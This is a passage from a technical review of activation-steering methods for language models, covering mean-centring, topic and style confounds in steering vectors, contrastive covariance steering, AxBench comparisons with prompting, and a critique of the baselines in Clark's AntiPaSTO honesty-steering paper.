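Most of PCA's advantage came from the choice of negative examples. PCA led the mean difference by 7 to 17 percentage points with the ordinary negatives, but with matched endings the lead disappeared in Gemma and shrank to less than 5 points in the other two models. Ye and colleagues say their PCA used centred differences, so its good results suggest that the pairs varied in how strongly they showed the target, or that the software centred the activations in some other way.

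## A topic planted in the examples: how unrelated meaning enters the vector

Steering vectors built from free text avoid the answer letters, but they can pick up the topic of the example texts. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues tested this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* by drawing about 90% of the examples for a concept from a single topic. The resulting vector pointed mostly towards that topic. They measure their vectors from a general average, a technique that arose from an older problem with averaging activations.

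### The offset that all texts share

Suppose a researcher wants to steer stories towards fantasy. Fantasy has no obvious opposite, so the simplest vector is the average activation of some fantasy stories. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, explain why this works badly. A model's activations aren't spread evenly around zero but lie off to one side, so they write the activation of text *i* as

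*x*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ*f* + *b* + *v*ᵢ

where *f* is the direction for what the stories have in common, *α*ᵢ is its strength in this text, *b* is an offset present in all text, and *v*ᵢ is everything peculiar to the text. Averaging over many stories removes most of *v*ᵢ and leaves *αf* + *b*. Mean-centring then subtracts the average activation of general text, which is roughly *b*.

If *b* is three times as long as each genre part, and the genre parts are at right angles to it and to each other, two uncentred vectors for different genres have a cosine similarity of 9/10. Jorgensen and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2-XL when they looked up the highest-ranked tokens for each vector. At layer 29, the uncentred vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports had the same top five tokens, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After centring, the top tokens included "enchanted" and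 "magical" for fantasy, and "victorious" and "cheering" for sports.

Centring also made a large difference to vectors for simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged GPT-J's activations on lists of solved examples, then added the average while the model answered a new question without examples. At layer 15, centring raised accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, later reported a rise from 32% to 64% for capitals and from 21% to 31% for antonyms. They tuned the strength and layer separately for each version, so the gain doesn't come only from the centred vector having a better length. It isn't clear when centring helps. In the earlier experiments it didn't improve every layer, and the size of the offset didn't predict which layers would benefit.

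*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) still uses this technique. It computes each vector from the prompt "Tell me about" plus a concept, then subtracts the average activation for 100 unrelated nouns. The average similarity between vectors for different concepts was 0.03, so hardly any common offset remained. The design is almost the same as the one in the repeng bug report, where centred PCA lost the concept of oceans altogether.

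### What a difference of two means keeps

The mean difference needs no separate centring, because the offset *b* is the same in the positive and negative examples and cancels. Jorgensen and colleagues suspect that this implicit centring is part of why contrast methods work. Topic and style, however, cancel only if they are balanced between the two sets of examples.

Mean-centring has the same weakness, because the general text serves as the negative examples. Jorgensen and colleagues used short stories written by GPT-3.5 as positive examples and web pages as general text. In an early layer, the tokens that the centred fantasy vector disfavoured most included "News", "Advertisement" and "Reply", and those for science fiction included "News", "Reuters" and "Opinion". Both vectors apparently encode the difference between stories and web pages as well as the genre. Subtracting the average over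 stories of several genres instead would probably have removed this difference.

Positive and negative texts collected from different sources will usually differ in several such ways at once. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) subtracted activations on general instructions and answers from activations on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. They used the mean difference to steer two models while the models answered everyday instructions, then had a language model name the most prominent new concept in each answer. For one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the concepts ranged from immune signalling and mouse models to "scientific studies".

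They then trained a small network to express each activation difference as a sum of a few components. Separate components made the model write about cell signalling, treatments and diseases, and another, which affected style, made it frame any subject in terms of research findings. A vector meant for medical content would also make the model write in the style of a research paper, because the medical examples were written that way. The concepts named for a single component were more similar to each other than those named for the mean difference, with average similarities of 0.33 to 0.46 compared with 0.14 to 0.21, though part of this gain came from discarding unclear components.

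### Ninety per cent on one topic

These cases show that topic and style enter the vector, but they don't show how much topic and style harm steering. To measure the harm, Xenos and colleagues changed the topics while keeping the concept and the number of examples the same. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the example instructions into five topic groups by their activations. One set of examples kept the natural mix of topics, while the other took about 90% of its examples from one group.

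The steering vector was the average activation for the target concept minus the grand mean, which is the average of all the concept averages. The score runs from 0 to 2 and combines how clearly the concept appears, how fluent the text is, and how well it fits the instruction. The vector scored 0.565 with the natural mix of examples and 0.306 with the skewed examples, where its cosine similarity to the topic direction was 0.849.

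If *u* is the topic direction, with length 1, and *δ* is the steering vector, then

*δ* − *u*(*u*ᵀ*δ*)

is the same vector without its topic part. This raised the score to 0.583, slightly above the score for the natural mix. The skewed examples therefore still contained enough information about the concept, and the topic part had spoiled the vector. Raising the strength would not have solved this, because it increases the push towards the topic as well.

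A simple model shows how a similarity of 0.85 could arise. Suppose that being on the planted topic moves an activation by 2.3 units along *u*, that having the concept moves it by 1 unit at right angles to *u*, and that each topic makes up a fifth of the examples for the other concepts. If 90% of the target's examples are on the planted topic, their average differs from the average for the other concepts by 1 unit of concept and (0.9 − 0.2) × 2.3 = 1.6 units of topic. The resulting vector, (1, 1.6), has a similarity of 0.85 to the topic and only 0.53 to the concept. If 30% of the target's examples were on the topic, the topic part would be 0.23 units and the similarity to the topic would be 0.22.

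So the experiment shows what a severe imbalance does, and a milder one would do less. The topics also came from grouping activations, so they are guaranteed to affect the activations strongly, whereas a subtle difference in style might affect them much less. If the examples for every concept had been skewed towards the same topic, subtracting the grand mean would have removed most of it.

### Keeping what is peculiar to the target

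Deleting the topic direction requires knowing the topic. Xenos and colleagues propose contrastive covariance steering (CCS), which needs only examples for several concepts, labeled by concept but not by topic. CCS assumes that a direction belongs to the target concept if the target's activations extend far along it and other concepts' activations don't.

Let *g* be the grand mean. For each concept, the scatter matrix *S* is the average of (*h* − *g*)(*h* − *g*)ᵀ over its activations *h*. For a direction *w* of length 1, *w*ᵀ*Sw* is the average squared distance from *g* along *w*. It counts both how much the activations vary and how far their average lies from *g*. The method combines these matrices into

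*A* = *S*(target) − *r* × (average *S* of the other concepts)

where *r* determines how heavily to penalise directions along which the other concepts extend. The *k* directions with the largest values of *w*ᵀ*Aw*, all at right angles to one another, form the columns of a matrix *W*. These are the leading eigenvectors of *A*, which standard software computes without any training. The steering vector is

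*v* = *WW*ᵀ(*μ* − *g*)

where *μ* is the target's average activation. Multiplying by *WW*ᵀ keeps the part of the vector that lies within the *k* directions and removes the rest.

In the simple model above, the activations for the other concepts vary along the topic direction because some of their texts are on the topic and most aren't. The table shows what happens to the vector (1, 1.6) when *k* = 1, assuming that the examples vary in no other way and that there are enough other concepts that the target barely affects the grand mean.

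| Weight *r* | Similarity to the concept | Similarity to the topic |
|---|---|---|
| No projection | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

With *r* = 0, the method is PCA on the target's activations, measured from the grand mean. This makes the vector slightly worse, because PCA picks out larger components and the topic is larger. Setting *r* = 1 hardly helps either, because the target's examples are concentrated on the topic and so extend further along it than the other examples do. Only a larger *r* offsets this.

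In the planted-topic experiment, CCS had no information about the topics. It reduced the similarity to the topic to 0.071 and scored 0.543, which was 88% of its score with the natural mix. It did slightly worse than deleting the known topic direction.

The projection can't remove a confound that is absent from the other concepts' examples. If every text about fishing is a list and no other text is, the penalty for the list direction is close to zero at any *r*, and the method treats lists as part of fishing. The projection may also remove meaning that belongs to the target if many of the other concepts are closely related to it and share that meaning.

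The number of other concepts matters for a similar reason. In a test on 20 AxBench concepts, adding 5 to 10 others clearly improved the results, adding 20 gave the best score, and adding 50 did slightly worse. A researcher with only one set of positive and negative examples can't expect the full benefit.

### The comparison with the mean difference and PCA

Xenos and colleagues also compared the methods on examples without a planted topic. They steered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B towards AxBench concepts, personality traits, emotions and truthful answers. The table gives results for two of the models. AxBench scores run from 0 to 2 and the others from 0 to 100.

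| Method | Gemma: TruthfulQA | Gemma: AxBench | Gemma: personality | Gemma: emotions | Qwen: personality | Qwen: emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 | 67.7 | 19.7 |
| Prompting | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 | 85.8 | 66.3 |
| CAA | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 | 77.2 | 61.9 |
| "RepE" | 79.9 | 0.44 | 75.8 | 78.4 | 71.8 | 60.7 |
| "PCA" | 85.7 | 0.53 | 72.7 | 77.5 | 81.2 | 63.1 |
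| CCS | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 | 86.3 | 80.1 |

CCS scored highest of the steering methods on every task in all three models, though a plain instruction in the prompt scored higher on AxBench. PCA beat CAA on AxBench, improving on the unsteered models by an average of 193%, compared with 143% for CAA. It also beat CAA on personality and emotions in Llama and Qwen, but not in Gemma.

The "PCA" and "RepE" baselines that Xenos and colleagues use differ from the usual versions. Their "PCA" is applied to the target's own activations, after subtracting their mean, and uses up to 32 components, while the PCA versions in *EasySteer* work on pairs of positive and negative examples. Their "RepE" subtracts the average negative activation from every positive one and takes the direction along which the differences have the largest average square. Zou and colleagues subtract within pairs and normalise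 each difference.

The modified version of RepE avoids the harmful centring by keeping the mean difference, but it doesn't use matched pairs, which cancel a shared topic. It subtracts the same average from every positive example, which leaves all the variation in topic, so the direction with the largest average squared projection may lie along the topic. This version did worse than CAA in every column of the table, but that doesn't show how Zou and colleagues' procedure would have done on well-matched pairs.

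PCA's lead over CAA depends partly on tuning. Xenos and colleagues chose the best strength for each concept and, for PCA, also the number of components, a setting that CAA doesn't have. PCA's best strength varied more across emotions than CAA's did. When they applied the same strength to all seven emotions, PCA gave a clearly worse trade-off than CAA between expressing the emotion and writing well. For five of the 50 AxBench concepts in Gemma, PCA's best strength was zero, so no amount of steering improved the score.

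CCS has even more settings, since *k* and *r* both need choosing. For AxBench, the chosen values of *r* ranged from 0 to 300. But with *k* = 32 and *r* = 1 throughout, CCS still beat all the other steering methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, so tuning explains only part of its advantage. One exception was personality in Gemma, where CCS scored 76.5 and CAA scored 77.2.

Some of the gain came from the grand mean rather than the projection. On AxBench, adding the projection to a vector measured from the grand mean raised the score by 0.17 to 0.19, about half of CCS's lead over CAA in Gemma. CAA's negative examples were texts without any of the concepts, so its vector may include whatever texts written to contain a concept have in common. Subtracting the grand mean removes this.

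The vectors also behaved differently in long conversations. Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen towards five AxBench concepts for 20 turns, with settings chosen on the first turn, and measured the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept. For CAA, that share fell from 36% to 10%, mostly because the model began repeating itself. PCA's replies stayed fluent, but only 9% of them were on the concept at the start and 4% at the end. For CCS, the share of fluent, on-concept replies fell from 93% to 80%.

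Xenos and colleagues were testing their own method, and a language model gave most of the scores. So they also asked 23 people to rate 296 AxBench answers without knowing which method had produced each one. The people ranked the five methods they saw in the same order as the language model did. Most answers had only one human rater, so the human ratings support the ranking more than the exact scores.

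### Removing what neutral texts have in common

Researchers can also use neutral text to find confounds. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for eight emotions in two Qwen models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. Each vector was the average activation for one emotion minus the average for the other seven. They then applied PCA to 12,810 emotionally neutral texts, kept enough components to explain half the variation, and projected these components out of the emotion vectors.

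One component was enough at the layers used for steering, because it explained more than 99% of the variation among neutral texts. Removing such components made the vectors much better at distinguishing emotions. Averaged over all layers, the chance that a text with the emotion scored higher along the vector than a text without it rose from 0.62 to 0.88 in the smaller model and from 0.61 to 0.89 in the larger one. Guessing would give 0.5.

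The projection also improved steering. Khan and colleagues combined the emotions into one vector from negative to positive and added it while the models judged tweets. At the highest strength, the vector changed the larger model's preference for "positive" over "negative" by 0.28 in log odds without the projection and by 1.21 with it. The strongest of 50 random directions changed it by 0.59. In an ordinary comparison, the uncleaned vector would have seemed no better than chance, although it contained the information needed for steering.

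The difference of averages contains so much of this component, which is also found in neutral text, because the component varies enormously from text to text. A constant offset would have cancelled, but here even a slight imbalance between the emotions leaves a large remainder. Text length is a possible cause of the imbalance. Many models give the first token of a text an activation with an extremely large norm. Khan and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of each text, so this activation would count for more in short texts. Vectors for emotions that people express briefly would then partly represent short text length.

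Khan and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise sentiment from the eight emotion scores, and the projection didn't improve them. On tweets in the smaller model, accuracy was 88.7% before the projection and 88.0% after. A trained classifier can learn to subtract a component that all its inputs share, but a steering vector is added with that component still in it, so high classification accuracy is not evidence that a vector is free of it.

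*Reading Between The Lines* (2026) uses the same procedure with 250 neutral stories. With the cleaned vectors, the correct emotion ranked 3.9th out of 23 on average, compared with 12th by chance. This confirms that the cleaned vectors distinguish emotions, but without a result for the uncleaned vectors, it provides little evidence of how much cleaning helps.

In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), the two groups of activations come from different points in a model's reasoning, and one group tends to come from harder steps. The mean difference therefore retains information about the subject and difficulty of the questions. To remove it, the researchers run the model on the questions alone, find the main directions in those activations and project them out. They call this a heuristic because the unwanted information may not lie exactly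 along those directions. The projection also weakens the intended signal if that signal overlaps with those directions.

*Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) goes further and removes the top principal components of the centred emotion differences themselves, on the grounds that they mostly reflect the writing task. RepE instead steers with the top component of such differences. Both approaches can be right, because the largest variation comes from the concept in some datasets and from a confound in others.

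### When the shared part belongs to the concept

Projecting out a supposed confound does harm when it is part of the concept. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) gives an example from Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time. Kuli computed emotion vectors as mean differences between emotional and neutral recordings by ten speakers. The vectors for anger, happiness and surprise pointed in similar directions, and steering towards anger or surprise mostly made the voice sound happy.

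Some of the similarity between the emotion vectors came from the speakers' voices. When Kuli compared vectors computed from different speakers, the similarity between emotions fell by about a third. The anger vector from one half of the speakers was still nearly as similar to the other half's surprise vector (0.60) as to its anger vector (0.65).

Kuli then removed the main direction that the emotion vectors shared, rescaling each vector to its former length. A classifier rated how likely the steered speech was to express each emotion:

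| Target | Shared direction kept | Half removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.184 | 0.288 | 0.016 |
| Happiness | 0.503 | 0.510 | 0.205 |
| Sadness | 0.647 | 0.644 | 0.701 |
| Surprise | 0.139 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

Removing half of the shared direction made speech steered towards anger sound more angry than happy for the first time, but removing all of it left hardly any anger. The shared direction may represent excitement, which is as necessary for an angry voice as for a happy one. For surprise, removing even half made the steering worse.

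## The baselines against prompting and trained methods

A user can get a model to write about rental equipment without a steering vector, by asking for it in the prompt or training the model on examples. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and training on hundreds of concepts, and the mean difference and PCA performed far worse. Clark later reported an even worse result for an arithmetic baseline, which changed no answers on a set of moral dilemmas.

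### Concepts, examples and scores in AxBench

AxBench takes its concepts from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A language model writes a short label for each direction, such as "References to rental services and associated equipment". Wu and colleagues used 500 labels for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B.

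Each concept has 144 training examples, half of them positive. The positive examples are GPT-4o mini's answers to instructions, written to include the concept. All concepts share the same negative examples, which are Gemma's answers to other instructions.

The detection test measures how well a vector separates texts that contain the concept from texts that don't. For the mean difference and PCA, a token's score is the dot product of its activation with the vector, and the token scores are combined into one score per text. The result is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. To make the test harder, GPT-4o mini writes some of the texts without the concept using a related word in a different sense.

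In the steering test, Gemma answers everyday instructions while the vector is added to its activations. GPT-4o mini then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/*concept* + 1/*relevance* + 1/*fluency*)

which is 0 if any of the three is 0. For example, Wu and colleagues steered Gemma towards "positive sentiments" with an SAE direction and asked it to explain natural selection. It began "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and described an event with enthusiastic attendees. This earned 1, 1 and 2 points, or 1.2 overall. A prompted answer that stayed closer to the question earned 1, 2 and 2, or 1.5.

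Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for every steering vector, chose the one that did best on five instructions, and scored it on five others. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Finetuning with LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| Full finetuning (2B model only) | not tested | 0.676 |
| Finetuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
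| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE direction chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector (trained) | 0.912 | 0.026 |

Finetuning trains the model itself, and LoReFT and LoRA are forms of it that use less compute because they train only a small addition to the model. The mean difference was the best of the untrained vectors, but its steering score was about a quarter of prompting's. If every successful answer scored 1.5 and all others scored 0, the mean difference would have succeeded on about 16% of answers and prompting on about 60%. The gap widened with model size, as prompting's score rose from about 0.7 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model while the mean difference's score hardly changed.

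GPT-4o mini wrote a prompt for each concept after being told that answers should refer to the concept even where it seems out of context. This instruction is close to what the concept score rewards, and GPT-4o mini was also the judge, which may have favoured prompting. On the other hand, prompting had no strength setting to tune.

### Why the mean difference detects better than it steers

The mean difference, the linear classifier and ReFT-r1 detected concepts about equally well, but their steering scores were 0.239, 0.098 and 0.543, respectively. Choosing the SAE direction by its detection score raised that score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. How well a direction detects a concept therefore does not reliably predict how well adding it steers the model.

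One reason is that a confound can help detection but harm steering. In AxBench, GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples under instructions to use plain text and to include the concept even if the answer became less coherent. Gemma wrote the negative examples without such instructions. For programming concepts, all the positive examples also answer programming questions, whereas 70% of the negative ones answer ordinary text questions.

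Suppose the concept moves an activation 1 unit, and the difference in authorship moves it 3 units at right angles to that. The mean difference is then (1, 3), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with the concept direction. The two sets of examples lie 3.2 units apart along this vector, compared with 1 unit along the concept alone, so ordinary negatives are easier to recognise. But steering with this vector moves the activation 3 units towards the other author's style for every unit towards the concept.

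The hard negatives limit this advantage in the detection test, because GPT-4o mini wrote those too. Still, a classifier that only counted words and had no access to activations reached 0.914, so much of the detection task evidently doesn't require knowing how the model represents a concept.

ReFT-r1 learned from the same examples, so the confound alone can't explain why it steered better. Its training differs in what it optimises. ReFT-r1 learns a direction *w* of length 1 and gives each token the score *h*·*w*, or zero if that is negative. During training, it replaces every activation *h* with

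*h* + (average of the *k* highest scores in the text) × *w*

and adjusts *w* so that the model assigns a higher probability to the positive examples. A direction that separates the examples but hardly affects the output gains little from this training. The mean difference includes such directions in proportion to how far apart the examples lie along them.

Training doesn't guarantee good steering, though. The supervised steering vector, trained only to make the positive examples more probable, steered worst of all. Wu and colleagues chose its training settings by detection score to save compute, so its result may underestimate what this kind of vector can do.

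### What "PCA" meant in AxBench

PCA's low score is weak evidence of how well the versions that use contrast pairs work. Wu and colleagues applied PCA to the positive examples alone, after subtracting their mean. All of these examples contain the concept, so the first component represents the concept only if its strength varies more among their tokens than anything else does.

Their LAT baseline is closer to RepE. It takes differences between randomly paired activations, so the concept can appear as variation. But the activations come from ordinary answers, without the template that Zou and colleagues use to make the model represent the concept at a known token. The first component may therefore capture differences between tokens instead of the concept.

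The sign may also have been a problem. The description of the two methods includes no step for choosing it, and all 14 strengths are positive, so none of them could have corrected a component that pointed away from the concept.

### What has changed since

Prompting has scored about as well in later work. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) had GPT-4o mini write new prompts averaging 93 tokens and obtained 1.079 on Gemma 2 9B. Trained steering has moved closer to prompting. Clark lists HyperSteer, which uses a second network to produce steering vectors, as roughly equal to prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) builds activation steering that imitates prompting.

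*Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the low rank of SAEs, arguing that they can outperform simple baselines. It selects each feature's strength from values between 100 and 575, in steps of 25, and averages the prompting results because a prompt has no strength to select. This would favour the SAEs if the same instructions were used to select the strength and to compute the score. Wu and colleagues avoided that by splitting their instructions between the two steps. They also attribute part of the SAEs' poor result to shallow labels, so better labels might change it too.

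The mean difference can also do better than its original score. Xenos and colleagues found that it reached almost half of prompting's score on AxBench concepts in Gemma 2 9B, and that PCA did slightly better. Their figures aren't directly comparable with the original ones because they used different concepts and examples.

The gap to optimised methods also varies with the target. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steered answers towards the levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of thinking tasks from remembering to creating. For the level "Understand", CAA scored 0.752 under AxBench's scoring, while two optimised methods scored 0.907 and 0.950. This gap is much smaller than the one between the mean difference and ReFT-r1.

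### Clark's argument about control

Clark published *AntiPaSTO* in January 2026 and revised it in May. He objects that the arithmetic baselines find directions that separate the examples, and that those directions do not necessarily control behaviour.

A direction that separates honest from dishonest prompts may have little effect on the model's answer, as a two-dimensional example shows. Let *g* describe how strongly each entry of an activation affects the log odds of answering "Yes". Adding a steering vector *s* at strength *λ* then changes the log odds by about *λ*(*g*·*s*). Suppose the first entry records which persona the prompt named and the second influences the answer, so that *g* is (0, 1). If the average difference between honest and dishonest prompts is (1, 0.05), it separates the prompts well, but adding it at strength 1 changes the log odds by only about 0.05. Adding (0, 1) at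 the same strength would change them by about 1, although the prompts barely differ along that direction.

At strength 20, the mean difference would also change the log odds by 1. Its direction is a poor choice only if steering at that strength damages the text or changes other answers. So an experiment at a single strength can't show whether a direction doesn't control the behavior or was applied too weakly.

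Clark's method, AntiPaSTO, learns from 800 pairs of honest and dishonest prompts. It uses gradient descent to adjust how selected weight matrices transform their inputs, rather than adding a vector. These adjustments are trained so that a setting of +1 moves the activations one way along the difference between the prompts and −1 moves them the other way. Two penalties keep the text coherent and make the answer probabilities shift in opposite directions. Training takes about an hour on an A100 data-centre GPU, compared with seconds for the arithmetic methods.

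The test uses DailyDilemmas, a set of 1,360 moral dilemmas with yes-or-no answers and labels for the values at stake. Clark counted how often steering changed the answer on dilemmas labelled for honesty. He added 40 control questions about arithmetic or arbitrary preferences, such as a favourite colour, which honesty steering should leave alone. Each cell gives the percentage of answers changed as intended, changed the wrong way, and changed on control questions:

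| Model | "ActAdd" | Simple prompt | AntiPaSTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 10.0 / 1.3 / 13.4 | 29.9 / 1.9 / 47.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 33.9 / 27.8 / 30.6 | 51.2 / 8.4 / 67.9 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 3.6 / 0.8 / 7.6 | 2.8 / 18.8 / 17.4 | 14.0 / 3.0 / 20.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.0 / 1.5 / 11.1 | 6.6 / 1.8 / 73.3 | 13.2 / 3.0 / 19.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 / 0.5 / 22.8 | 31.5 / 20.7 / 34.2 | 12.9 / 3.0 / 50.6 |

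The first row shows Clark's main result. The AntiPaSTO figures for the 12B Gemma and the Llama model are the best of several exploratory runs.

### Which vector was "ActAdd"?

Clark describes the baseline in several ways. His main table cites both Turner and colleagues and Vogel's library repeng, and his appendix calls the method "PCA/mean diff". His blog post, *This is the post accompanying an alignment steering paper*, labels the same row of zeros "RepEng (mean-diff)". None of these descriptions matches the single-pair method that Turner and colleagues called activation addition.

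Whether Clark used PCA or the mean difference matters because repeng defaults to centred PCA, which loses the concept if the activation differences are nearly constant. His paired prompts differ by only one word, so the default may have discarded the honesty direction before steering began. The post indicates that he used the mean difference, in which case centring can't explain his results.

In that case, the push was probably too small. Clark tested strengths of −1, 0 and 1, and doesn't report searching for a better strength or layer for the baseline. In repeng's example, which steers 13 layers of Mistral 7B at once, a strength of 1 works well, but at 2.2 the model's output turns into repeated letters. On a model with much longer activations, a strength of 1 would be a far weaker intervention.

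The zeros support the same conclusion. A strong push in a useless direction should change at least some answers, if only those on which the model was undecided. In the two Gemma models in the table, the baseline changed no answers on either the dilemmas or the control questions. Clark attributes the baseline's low scores to off-target effects, but these two models showed none.

On Qwen3 4B, where the baseline had an effect, it performed about as well as the trained method, AntiPaSTO. Intended changes minus wrong changes came to 10.5% for the baseline and 10.2% for AntiPaSTO, and the baseline changed fewer control answers. This contradicts the post's statement that arithmetic steering scored about zero on all the models tested.

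Clark also put unequal effort into the two methods. He chose small models because they allowed more than 2,400 runs for developing AntiPaSTO, and many trained alternatives failed along the way. When he replaced AntiPaSTO's way of adjusting the weights with LoRA, its score in that experiment fell from 21.4 to 1.0. Gradient descent alone was therefore not enough to find a controllable direction, and the comparison with "ActAdd" can't isolate what a method based on arithmetic lacks.

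AxBench supports Clark's distinction better than his own experiment does. It compares the mean difference and ReFT-r1, which are both single vectors of length 1, learned from the same examples and with strengths tuned in the same way. The two detect concepts equally well, but ReFT-r1 steers more than twice as well. Clark also cites AxBench as showing that classifiers consistently outperform arithmetic, but in its steering test the classifier scored less than half as much as the mean difference.

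### The score and the control questions

On Gemma 3 1B, AntiPaSTO changed three times as many answers as the simple prompt, but its score was seven times as high, 31.2 against 4.5. The score gives more weight to answers the unsteered model was confident about. This weighting lowers the share of intended changes from 29.9% to 26.9% for AntiPaSTO and from 10.0% to 2.9% for the prompt, which mostly changed uncertain answers. AntiPaSTO's lead over the arithmetic baseline on Qwen3 4B, 9.3 against 6.1, also comes from this weighting.

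Let *n* be the weighted share of intended changes minus wrong ones, set to zero if negative, and let *c* be the share of control answers changed. Clark combines precision, *n*/(*n* + *c*), with recall, *n*, in an F1 score, which simplifies to

2*n* / (1 + *n* + *c*)

A further factor penalises answers in which "Yes" and "No" lose probability to other tokens. Without it, the formula gives 29 for AntiPaSTO and 4.3 for the prompt, close to the published scores.

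In this formula, changes to control answers lower the score only a little. With *n* = 0.253 and *c* = 0.470, AntiPaSTO gets 29 points. It would get 40 if it had changed no control answers, and 22 if it had changed all of them. A method that changes nothing gets 0. The formula therefore ranks a strong intervention with many side effects above a weak one with none.

The post reports that AntiPaSTO changed 2.1% of the control answers, while the revised paper reports 47.0%. The published score fits the higher figure better, since 2.1% would give about 40 points. If 47.0% is correct, the method changed answers more often on the unrelated control questions than on dilemmas about honesty.

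Its effect on the dilemmas was not random, because intended changes outnumbered wrong ones by about 16 to 1. But a general push towards "Yes" or "No" could produce the same pattern if honesty usually favoured one answer. Reporting the results separately for dilemmas where honesty favours "Yes" and where it favours "No" would test this, much as swapping the letters did for multiple-choice vectors.

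The revised paper also includes a prompt written by a language model, as in AxBench. This prompt scored 13.0, which reduces AntiPaSTO's lead over prompting from a factor of 6.9 to 2.4. AntiPaSTO scored higher than this prompt on five of six values, but on some the results varied widely between runs. For friendliness, it averaged 12.8 with a standard deviation of 15.1. On Llama 3.1 8B, even the simple prompt scored higher than AntiPaSTO, at 19.9 against 9.4.

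### What makes a baseline fair

An arithmetic baseline needs its own search over steering strength, on questions that the final test doesn't use. The search should extend until the text breaks down or unrelated answers start to change. Otherwise, a low score could reflect weak steering rather than a poor direction. Comparing methods across the whole range of strengths is even more informative. Wu and colleagues plotted how concept and relevance scores changed with strength, and ReFT-r1 had the highest concept score at every level of relevance. The same comparison for *AntiPaSTO* would show how many dilemma answers each method changes when both change, say, 10% of control answers.

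The layer also needs to be tuned. In AxBench, the mean difference scored 0.297 and 0.322 at the earlier layer of the two models, but only 0.178 and 0.158 at the later layer. A trained method tuned over many layers and settings has an unfair advantage over a baseline tested only at a default layer.

Unequal vector lengths complicate the comparison in AxBench, as they did in Im and Li's. Wu and colleagues gave each steering vector length 1 but then multiplied it by the largest detection score it had produced, so two methods with the same strength setting could push the model by different amounts.

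If a steering vector changes no answers, it helps to try a random vector of the same length. If that changes no answers either, the steering is probably too weak to test the direction. This fits bamdad's advice, given after finding the bugs in repeng, to "validate the instrument before you trust a null". AxBench's table has neither a random vector nor an unsteered model, so it isn't clear whether PCA's score of 0.105 is an improvement over no steering. In the experiments by Xenos and colleagues, unsteered Gemma scored 0.17 on AxBench concepts.

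Papers that use a label such as "PCA" or "ActAdd" should also specify the calculation it refers to. *SteeringSafety* (2025) makes the methods easier to distinguish by running the mean difference, CAA, PCA and LAT in one framework on three models. Repeated runs also matter, because a single set of examples can give unusually good results by chance. *Painless Activation Steering* (2025) averages its results over three models and 15 trials and gives confidence intervals.

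Finally, the comparison should include a prompt, since most users would try prompting first. *RealControlBench* (2026) tests ordinary prompting alongside six steering methods. The prompt needs as much care as the vector, because the score on Clark's honesty test nearly tripled when a language model wrote the prompt.
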